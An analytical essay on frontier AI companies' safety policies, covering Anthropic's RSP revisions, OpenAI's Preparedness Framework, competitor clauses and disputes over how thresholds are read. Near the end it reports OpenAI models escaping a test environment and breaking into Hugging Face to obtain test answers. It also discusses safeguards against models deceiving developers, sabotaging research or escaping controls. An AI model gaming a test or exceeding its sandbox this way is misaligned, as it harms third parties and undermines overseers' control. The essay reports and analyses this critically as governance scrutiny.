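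Anthropic may change the goals, though it says it will try not to make them less ambitious just because it can't meet them. If it misses one, it has to say so in its next Risk Report, but it doesn't have to delay a model. In April 2026 it reported meeting two goals: launching its experimental security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. It could meet both by starting or writing something. It then replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects, which should be a better test.

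Risk Reports are a clearer improvement. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an assessment of all its publicly available models and some that it uses only internally. It must estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards, say where it falls short of its own recommendations for the industry, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. The old reports mainly assessed whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards for it were adequate. Readers of a Risk Report can also learn whether Anthropic is going ahead with a model that it considers dangerous.

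The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide what to do about the model. They then send the report to the board and the trust, whose approval they need only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

Outside review is required only when a report meets two conditions. It must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic must have removed so much from the public version that an outside researcher could not properly judge its conclusions. The second condition gives Anthropic a reason to publish more. The first means that when outsiders must see the full report depends on how one threshold is defined. When it released version 3.0, Anthropic said that none of its models required a review yet, though it was already testing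 the process.

### Four updates between April and July 2026

Version 3.1, in April, mostly clarified the policy. Version 3.0 had set the threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. It was unclear whether this meant doubling the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and in version 3.1 Anthropic specified the pace of progress. If models normally became nine times better in a year, by its measure of computing power and methods combined, doubling the pace would make them 81 times better, the equivalent of two normal years. Models would also meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

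Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Under the current wording, it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even where the policy does not require a pause. This clarified the company's position but did not restore the promise, since any company is free to pause.

Anthropic tightened the policy later in April with version 3.2. It gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and promised to brief the trust regularly.

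Version 3.3, in May, made the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons easier to cross in one way and harder in another. Under version 3.0, a model would cross it by significantly helping an expert team make weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. Now the harm need only be comparable to the pandemic, but the model must be able to stand in, from design to use, for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Which change matters more depends on whether models become useful assistants to weapon makers long before they can replace the specialists.

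Anthropic made five changes in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026 and was still current in early December. The most important again concerned automated research. Under version 3.1, the company would compare the actual pace of progress with the pace it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic saw before AI contributed significantly. The company must also think further acceleration is likely, whereas previously it only had to think it possible.

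Anthropic explained it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI tools speed up research while other factors slow it down, overall progress might stay steady, and the threshold would not be met. This reason is coherent, but the change loosens the threshold. AI could do a very large share of the research without crossing it, if progress stayed steady and the models could not replace the entire research staff. Because the same threshold defines a "highly capable" model, the change also delays the point at which compulsory outside review and the remaining promises to hold back take effect.

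The other changes in version 3.4 were smaller:

- **Loosened:** Anthropic must now show complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, where before it had to show them to all staff with regular clearance. The rest get a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.
- **Loosened slightly:** a report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication.
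- **Tightened:** Anthropic must disclose each redaction in a public report, as it had already done in its previous one.
- **Clarified:** several reviewers may divide a report among them, provided that at least one of them sees each part in full.

The policy narrowed again between versions 3.0 and 3.4. Under version 3.0, a Risk Report had to cover an internal model if it posed significant extra risks under any of the four thresholds. The current version, 3.4, mentions only risks from misaligned models and automated research, so Anthropic no longer has to include an internal model solely because it is better at helping to make weapons.

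### Who can change the policy

The revision clause has changed much less than the rest of the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The trustees cannot block an amendment themselves, but they elect most of the directors who vote on it.

The clause contains no waiting period. In versions 2.0 and 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish a new text before any change took effect. Since version 3.0, it may publish the text on the day it takes effect. The two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested would be impractical in this industry, but even a month would give employees and outside experts time to object while the old rule still applied. The clause also sets no stricter requirements for loosening a safeguard than for making a minor correction.

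The two officers who propose amendments also approve Risk Reports, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The same few people can therefore read a term narrowly, decide a model satisfies it, or ask the board to remove it. But outsiders have a good record of the changes. The clause requires Anthropic to log the differences between versions, and the company's updates page links to earlier texts and, for most of the recent amendments, to marked-up comparisons.

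### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic justifies the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that one company's pause may achieve little because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If careful developers stop while others carry on, it says, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research or benefit the public. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind. Giving it up early was more open than breaking it later under pressure, but a commitment to pause is useful mainly when a company has strong reasons not to pause.

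In 2023, Anthropic reasoned that if each developer excused its own risks by pointing to the others, all of them would lower their standards. It therefore would not count other companies' language models when judging the risks of its own. In 2026, it reasoned that a developer that ignores its rivals may leave the world less safe. Both effects are possible, and the 2023 argument is stronger the more rivals tend to copy Anthropic's restraint. Anthropic also somewhat exaggerated the contrast by describing the old policy as applying "without regard to" what others did, although since October 2024 a footnote had let the company lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

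Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced version 3.0. It said that the evidence about dangerous abilities had proved too ambiguous to persuade others to act, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. For example, it cited the research organization RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

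In 2023, Anthropic used the difficulty of the safeguards as part of its case for the promise. It wrote that meeting higher levels might require research breakthroughs, and that the prospect of a pause would motivate it to make them. The later argument differs in that a company can work harder on a research problem but cannot make a government help protect its computers. A pause with no foreseeable end is also much harder to accept than one the company can end through its own work.

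In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky defends the rewrite by going back to what he and METR wanted in 2023, though he presents this as his own thinking and not METR's. His first goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. The old policy could have tempted Anthropic to lower its standards. According to its announcement, the company could have kept its promise by defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's intent. A company that must stop if it finds that a threshold has been crossed also has a reason to avoid that finding. Version 3.0 weakens this incentive by reducing the consequences of the finding. An independent judge would also have weakened it while leaving the promise in place, but no organization had the access and authority for that role.

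Anthropic also says that it always intended the policy to be a "living document". From the first version on, it did tell readers that it expected to make changes, and nothing in the revision clause ruled out a rewrite. But readers had less reason to expect this particular change. In 2023 Anthropic had told them that most updates would be incremental, and had described a substantial loosening only for an emergency that it would discuss with governments. The 2026 rewrite was neither incremental nor a response to an emergency.

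Critics say that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding, and that people chose careers on that basis. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic said it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", and in version 2.0 it called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without safeguards. In context, "binding" may have meant only that the constraints would be hard to meet, not that the company could never remove them, but a job applicant could reasonably have understood it either way.

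Independent readers also took the old text to be a real promise. Williams and Freund describe it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. The news also reached people who do not normally follow AI policy, through outlets such as PC Gamer, whose article *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* called the pause the company's "core commitment".

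The rewrite has already led at least one specialist to read Anthropic's promises less closely. Mowshowitz wrote that he would normally have paid more attention to the new policy's exact wording. He still expected the policy to have some influence on the company's actions, but he saw flexibility as its fundamental design principle.

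## What have other companies promised, and what do competitor clauses allow?

Williams and Freund note that many other companies modeled their scaling policies on Anthropic's. Anthropic's main competitors include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their promises to stop differ in how dangerous a model must be before the promise applies, and in whether the company must then stop releasing the model or stop building it. Several of these promises also depend on what rivals do.

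### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and called it a "living document". The company said it would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It promised to deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards, and to develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

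OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) keeps only the top two risk levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology, for example, if it can help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological threat. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls the model needs. The framework separately requires adequate safeguards during the development of any Critical model, so OpenAI cannot resume work just by specifying them.

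OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model became Critical. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra would reach this level. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described a broader framework as future work. The company paused parts of its research while it tightened security. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI therefore worked out much of what a Critical model requires when it already had one.

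Version 2 also dropped persuasion from the framework. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. It said it would address persuasion through rules for its models' behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, replied that society could not be expected to cope with persuasion at the old Critical level, even with advance warning. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research.

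OpenAI has since brought some of these subjects back to meet legal requirements in California and Europe. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published for that purpose in May 2026, includes harmful manipulation and nuclear weapons in its risk tiers. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation for managing the most serious risks and included practices that go beyond the law.

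*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critical review, credits version 2 with a more sensible structure and with covering the danger that a misaligned model could pose inside the company. But it concludes that the policy "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

### Google DeepMind and Google's weapons pledge

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework uses "critical capability levels" as triggers. These are levels at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. If a model set off an early warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps instead of pausing, such as running more precise tests.

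The second version of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, required an internal governance body to approve a written safety argument before the general release of a model that had reached a critical level for misuse. It also described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that Google DeepMind's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A year later, Anthropic similarly separated its own plans from its advice to the industry. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control to the risks it covered, and extended the safety arguments to some large internal deployments.

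On the day it published the second version, Google also removed an older and simpler promise. In June 2018, after employees protested its work analyzing drone footage for the US military, Google had listed applications of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The 2025 principles have no such list, but commit Google to human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

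James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. The 2018 exclusions had no competitor clause, but Google still cited competition when it dropped them, so a company can evidently take its rivals into account even when its promise has no such clause.

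### Meta and xAI

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, first published in February 2025, restricts models at two risk levels. A model is "high" risk if it would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, and Meta would not release such a model until it had reduced the risk. A model is "critical" risk if it would "uniquely" enable such an attack, and Meta would stop developing it if the company could not reduce the danger. The word "uniquely" makes the stopping rule depend on competitors without a separate competitor clause. If a rival's model already makes the attack possible, Meta can argue that its own model does not uniquely enable it.

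xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a draft in February 2025 that covered only future systems it was not yet developing. The version it adopted that August uses test scores as conditions for deployment. A model should answer fewer than one in twenty dangerous requests, and it should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Numbers like these are easier to check than a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize", but a model that lied 49% of the time would still pass. The limits apply to deployment, so a model that fails can stay in development.

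### Four competitor clauses

The table compares the wording that METR suggested in 2023 with three clauses that companies adopted.

| Clause | What a rival must do | What the company may do | Whom it must tell or consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2023 | Create unacceptable risk by scaling, with every other remedy exhausted | Continue scaling | Employees, its board and state authorities |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Scale so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its own restrictions | Governments |
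| Anthropic, 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards | The US government, with a case for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Develop or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards in that area | The public |

METR set the most demanding conditions for using the clause. The developer would have to state that AI systems, including its own, posed catastrophic risks that were immediate and not just hypothetical. It would also have to keep testing its models and working with governments on limits that would apply to every developer. Few companies would want to tell regulators and customers that their own systems were so dangerous, which would discourage them from using the clause as an excuse.

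Anthropic's 2023 exception applied to fewer situations than the 2024 footnote. In its example, which Williams and Freund quote, the offender was a "clearly bad actor" and AI had to be useful in defending against it. A merely careless rival would not have qualified, but it could under the 2024 footnote, even before it had built the dangerous model, as long as it was on track to do so soon.

OpenAI set a stricter standard of evidence. Before adjusting its own safeguards, it must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has already developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so a forecast is not enough. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

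The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is weak if the rival is very careless. Suppose OpenAI's normal safeguards score 90 on some scale and the rival's score 20. OpenAI could drop to 21 and still meet the requirement. Only the judgment about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself, would stop it from going that low.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including models that other companies have released. That part of the framework does not separately require OpenAI to tell the public how much this affected its decision. For Astra, OpenAI argued that its own safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release, and it did not cite the clause.

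### Marginal risk

All these clauses rely to some extent on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of other available models. Sometimes this is the right thing to measure. If anyone can download an unguarded model that helps with cyberattacks, an attacker has little reason to try to get past the safeguards on an equally capable one. Withholding the guarded model would then do little to protect the public and would deprive honest users of it.

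The argument is weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. If a company might lose control of its own system, a rival's unsafe system does not make that less likely, and the public faces both risks.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose a careless company's model creates a 4% chance of catastrophe, and three more companies each add one percentage point by releasing models with reduced safeguards. Ignoring any overlap, the total rises to 7%. The first of the three raises the existing risk by a quarter, the next by a fifth and the last by a sixth, so each release looks smaller than the one before. Each company could accurately call its own addition modest, even though together they raised the risk by 75%.

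A company can limit this effect by comparing its models with the technology available at a fixed date in the past. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. With a fixed baseline, rivals' later releases cannot make a new model appear to fall short of the threshold, but they can still affect what the company does after the model has crossed it.

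Anthropic's current policy has the most detailed rules for this kind of argument. If the company judges that the industry's total risk is high, and justifies going ahead "based partly" on marginal risk, its Risk Report must cover four more subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
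- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. This gives the trustees a veto over the report, but they have no veto over changes to the policy, including a change that would remove this power. The policy does not define "major role", so the Responsible Scaling Officer decides whether the argument played one. The trustees' approval covers only the report, not the release, and the policy doesn't specify whether Anthropic needs their approval before it releases a model between reports.

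These rules are still stricter than OpenAI's in one respect, because Anthropic must say publicly when it considers its own models dangerous in absolute terms, however little they add to the danger from others. This preserves part of the admission METR wanted. Williams and Freund doubt that such a disclosure would have the same effect as a pause, because they expect a report that describes unacceptable risk while defending a release to attract less attention from the public and regulators.

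### Anthropic's three scenarios

The earlier competitor clauses let a company out of a promise, but Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced three scenarios in which Anthropic takes on additional duties. Their terms are the same in version 3.4.

If Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. For example, if the safety work takes fourteen months but the lead lasts nine, the company may go ahead before the work is finished.

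**Competitors have strong safety measures.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor that has developed a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can.

If there is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match the result but will not necessarily delay anything. This is the only scenario that does not require a highly capable model.

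None of these duties to delay applies if several companies are close to highly capable models and at least one cannot show that its own is safe. A race would be most dangerous in this situation, but Anthropic excludes it on the grounds that pausing alone might do more harm than good. Anthropic may also continue when it cannot tell which scenario it is in. It concedes that it will often lack the information to decide and will have to use its judgment.

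A condition that every rival must meet is hard to satisfy. If Anthropic has four relevant rivals and each has an independent 70% chance of being demonstrably safe, the chance that all four meet the condition is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The table shows the result for other values.

| Chance that each rival is demonstrably safe | Chance that all four are |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 41% |
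| 90% | 66% |
| 95% | 81% |

The true figure could be higher or lower. The chance would be 49% if only two rivals were close to a highly capable model, and 70% if the four always moved together, for instance because one law governed them all. But the calculation assumes that a safe rival can always prove it is safe. If each rival had a 70% chance of being safe, and Anthropic could obtain strong evidence of this only 80% of the time, the chance for all four would fall to about 10%.

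Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards and let the company lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones, whereas the new policy starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. If Anthropic knew everything about its rivals, the two policies could lead to much the same behavior. They differ most when it knows little, because the old policy would still hold it to its promise of strong safeguards, and the new one contains no such promise.

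### How one company can release the others

When a competitor clause releases one company from its pause, that can also trigger the clauses of others. Karnofsky's short version releases a company once a non-complying actor is close to building more capable models. Suppose a score measures each company's best model, and "close" means within five points. Companies A, B and C have paused at scores of 82, 90 and 98. Company N, which never made a promise, is at 80.

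N is within five points of A, so A may resume, and A trains a model that scores 87. A is no longer complying and is now within five points of B, so B may resume too. B reaches 95, which lets C resume. N was 18 points behind C, too far to let C resume directly.

Better wording can interrupt this sequence. A clause could exclude any company that had resumed only because its own clause allowed it to. OpenAI's wording has a similar effect, because a rival triggers it only if it lacks comparable safeguards. If company A resumed with comparable safeguards, OpenAI would have to keep its own. Appendix A is less robust because a single unsafe competitor is enough to end Anthropic's duty to match the others. If all the leading companies copied that wording, one unsafe competitor could release them all from that duty at once.

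Companies may also weaken their policies in response to one another. Williams and Freund worried in 2026 that other companies would cite Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to lower their own commitments, particularly on pausing deployment, without adopting the reports and public goals that came with it.

### The case for making promises conditional

The main defense of these clauses is the argument Anthropic made for its 2026 rewrite, that a lone pause may let careless rivals take the lead. Suppose a careful company has a 75% chance of building the decisive model first, and a careless rival has a 25% chance. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% when the careful company is first and 20% when the rival is, the overall risk is 8.75%. A pause would reduce the risk to 2% if the careful company were still first. But if the pause also cut its chance of being first to 40%, the overall risk would rise to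 12.8%, and an unconditional promise would still require the company to pause.

Whether the pause lowers the overall risk depends on how much ground the company would lose. In this example, it does as long as the rival's chance of being first stays below 37.5%. A short pause by a company with a long lead would probably meet that condition, which supports Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead.

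The company must also estimate its own risk correctly. If its true risk without a pause were 12% instead of 5%, continuing would bring the overall risk to 14%, and pausing would be safer. Each company in a race may believe it is the careful one, and its employees and investors have reasons to agree. An outside judge would help, and Anthropic says third parties governing all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to implement its recommendations.

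Unlike unconditional promises, conditional ones can also reward rivals for caution. Suppose a rival gains 6 if both companies hold back, 3 if both race, 8 if it races while the other holds back, and nothing if it holds back alone. The table shows the rival's gain under each kind of promise.

| The first company's promise | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause whatever the rival does | 6 | 8 |
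| Pause only if the rival does | 6 | 3 |

The conditional promise gives the rival a reason to hold back, because the other company would stop restraining itself if the rival raced. With an unconditional pause, the rival has a reason to race. A company that cares about the total danger could therefore achieve more with the conditional promise, even though it sounds weaker.

This works only if each company can see what the other is doing. If the first company failed to recognize the rival's restraint and raced, the rival would get nothing, so holding back is worthwhile only if the first company recognizes that restraint more than half the time. The reward also shrinks as the number of rivals grows. Under the second scenario in Appendix A, one rival's caution makes a difference only if the other three are demonstrably safe. If each has a 70% chance of being demonstrably safe, all three are 34%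 of the time.

Another argument is that an openly conditional promise is more honest than an absolute one the company does not expect to keep. Williams and Freund preferred Anthropic's open rewrite of its promise. They think that if the company had kept the old version and relied on the escape clause, it would have been tempted to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

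These arguments apply mainly to long, damaging delays. Williams and Freund suggest that, regardless of what its competitors did, Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required board approval for any model above a certain level of ability. These measures would hardly affect its competitive position, so its rivals' behavior gives it little reason to omit them.

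### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was concerned that the final stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

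This promise goes further than a pause because OpenAI would stop competing altogether. It is also easier to trigger than Anthropic's duty to match its competitors. OpenAI would need to be satisfied with only the project that was about to succeed, so the equivalent chance of meeting the condition would be 70% instead of 24%. Two careful companies that worked together would also not have to fear losing to each other.

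The charter was still on OpenAI's website in 2025, but the company had not invoked the clause, even though executives at some rival laboratories were predicting something like AGI within a few years. OpenAI can avoid acting on the charter without amending it, because the company decides which projects share its values and how close they are to AGI, and it has an obvious interest in finding that none qualifies. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for similar development outside OpenAI. Under the charter, such development could oblige OpenAI to stop competing.

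## How can a company weaken a promise without rewriting it?

Scaling policies leave room for reinterpretation on four questions: whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, what counts as deploying it, whether a safeguard is good enough, and what an unclear sentence requires. The table shows who decides each question under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and how much outsiders can check.

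| Decision | Who makes it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | The Safety Advisory Group, using "holistic judgment" | Published test scores |
| Does the policy cover this model or use? | The same group, if the answer is unclear | Whether a release comes with its own safety report |
| Are the safeguards sufficient? | The group recommends, and OpenAI's leadership decides | A public summary of a confidential report |
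| What does the text require? | OpenAI, in practice | The full text |

A board committee oversees these decisions, but nobody outside the company has a vote. Outsiders can check a promise's wording far more easily than the facts about a model, and the best-documented dispute so far is about wording.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company was not certain the model belonged at that level but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests of hacking ability.

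For a High model, the framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. A model that is good at hacking might be able to escape the controls on it while employees are using it.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken its own framework, which California law now requires it to follow. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had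 not shown this. In the system card, which relied on this reading, the company said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it would make the intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the cybersecurity section of the framework, but only in the column that describes the risk. The column that lists required safeguards has no such condition. Another table already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any area. This favors the critics' reading, because the cybersecurity requirement would add little to that rule if it also depended on autonomy.

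Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, which made the allegation. A more useful reading predates the dispute. In April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, with the qualifier "probably". A careful reader with no release to argue about understood the text much as the critics later did, but was not quite sure.

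In practice, the two readings differ in the burden of proof. Under the framework, one way to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm is to show that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. On the critics' reading, OpenAI could still have used the model widely in-house, but only after making this argument in a report and persuading its Safety Advisory Group. On OpenAI's reading, the company needed no such report unless it found that the model had long-range autonomy.

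OpenAI would have had trouble proving the point. It conceded that it had no "robust evaluations" of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a test of work at a computer's command line, and on the judgment of its own experts. The other evidence was mixed:

- In its simulated network attacks, OpenAI saw results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy".
- Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress after tens of hours of analysis.
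- The model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks by Irregular, a security company.

OpenAI was also monitoring its employees' use of the model, and thought the results suggested that the model had a low tendency to misbehave. But this monitoring reviewed activity after the fact, and the company acknowledged that it did not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment. OpenAI could therefore hardly argue that it had met the stricter standard anyway.

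Nobody with authority over OpenAI has publicly settled the question, and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The critics have the better reading of the text, in part because OpenAI could have clarified the sentence before the release. Still, OpenAI may not have invented its interpretation for the release, since the phrase it relied on had been in the framework for ten months.

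### Whether a model has crossed a threshold

The dispute returned in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the models had operated on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). OpenAI could no longer easily argue that its models lacked long-range autonomy, even if that had been true of GPT-5.3-Codex.

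Several experts thought the models had also reached the Critical level, which would have obliged OpenAI to halt further development. Under the framework, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Johnston thought a plain reading covered the Hugging Face attack. But he granted that "all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than the models had used, such as ones that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. That objection applies only to the first condition. Under the second condition, the dispute would be over whether the attack was new, how general the goal was, and how well Hugging Face had protected itself.

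OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating. In August, it wrote that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On September 1, it called Astra, which had played no part in the attack, the first model it was designating as Critical. This implies that the unreleased model had not been rated Critical either. OpenAI did not explain in either announcement why the attack did not meet the threshold.

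OpenAI gave much more evidence for Astra's rating. The model had taken over a well-protected browser and combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control of it. Outsiders can infer from this roughly what OpenAI means by Critical, which they could not have done in July.

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It reported in the system card that the model had "saturated" most of its automated tests, meaning that it scored too high for the tests to rule out that ability. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of sixteen employees. None of them thought that better tools and software around the model could let it replace such a researcher within three months.

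Employees who work with a model every day may be the best available witnesses to what it can do, because they can notice failures that a short test would miss, such as losing track of priorities during a week-long project. But sixteen is a small sample. If 10% of the relevant staff had disagreed, a random group of sixteen would still have contained no dissenters about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). The main weakness, which a larger survey would not remove, is that all the respondents worked for the company that stood to lose from a positive answer. Outsiders could not repeat the survey or question the respondents.

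Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher, though he did not believe the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. In this case, Anthropic also made it less important whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. It published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, much like the argument the policy would have required if the model had crossed it. A company trying to avoid its obligations would have had little reason to publish that report.

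Anthropic's later threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, requires a different judgment. Someone at the company must now estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Suppose progress is running at 1.8 times its earlier pace. If a shortage of chips or another factor would have slowed it to 0.8 times the earlier pace without AI, then AI has more than doubled it. If it would have stayed at the earlier pace, AI has not. In July 2026, Anthropic added the condition that progress must also be twice as fast as its earlier best, so 1.8 would now fall short in both cases. The added condition makes the threshold easier to check but, in the first case, harder to cross.

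### What the promise covers

A company can also accept a strict rule but decide that it does not apply to a particular model. Google DeepMind has committed to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

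When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. It later said that further safety tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model. That is plausible but unproven, since a mode that thinks for longer can score higher without a new model. But the commitment also covers large increases in performance, so Google's first reply addressed only part of it.

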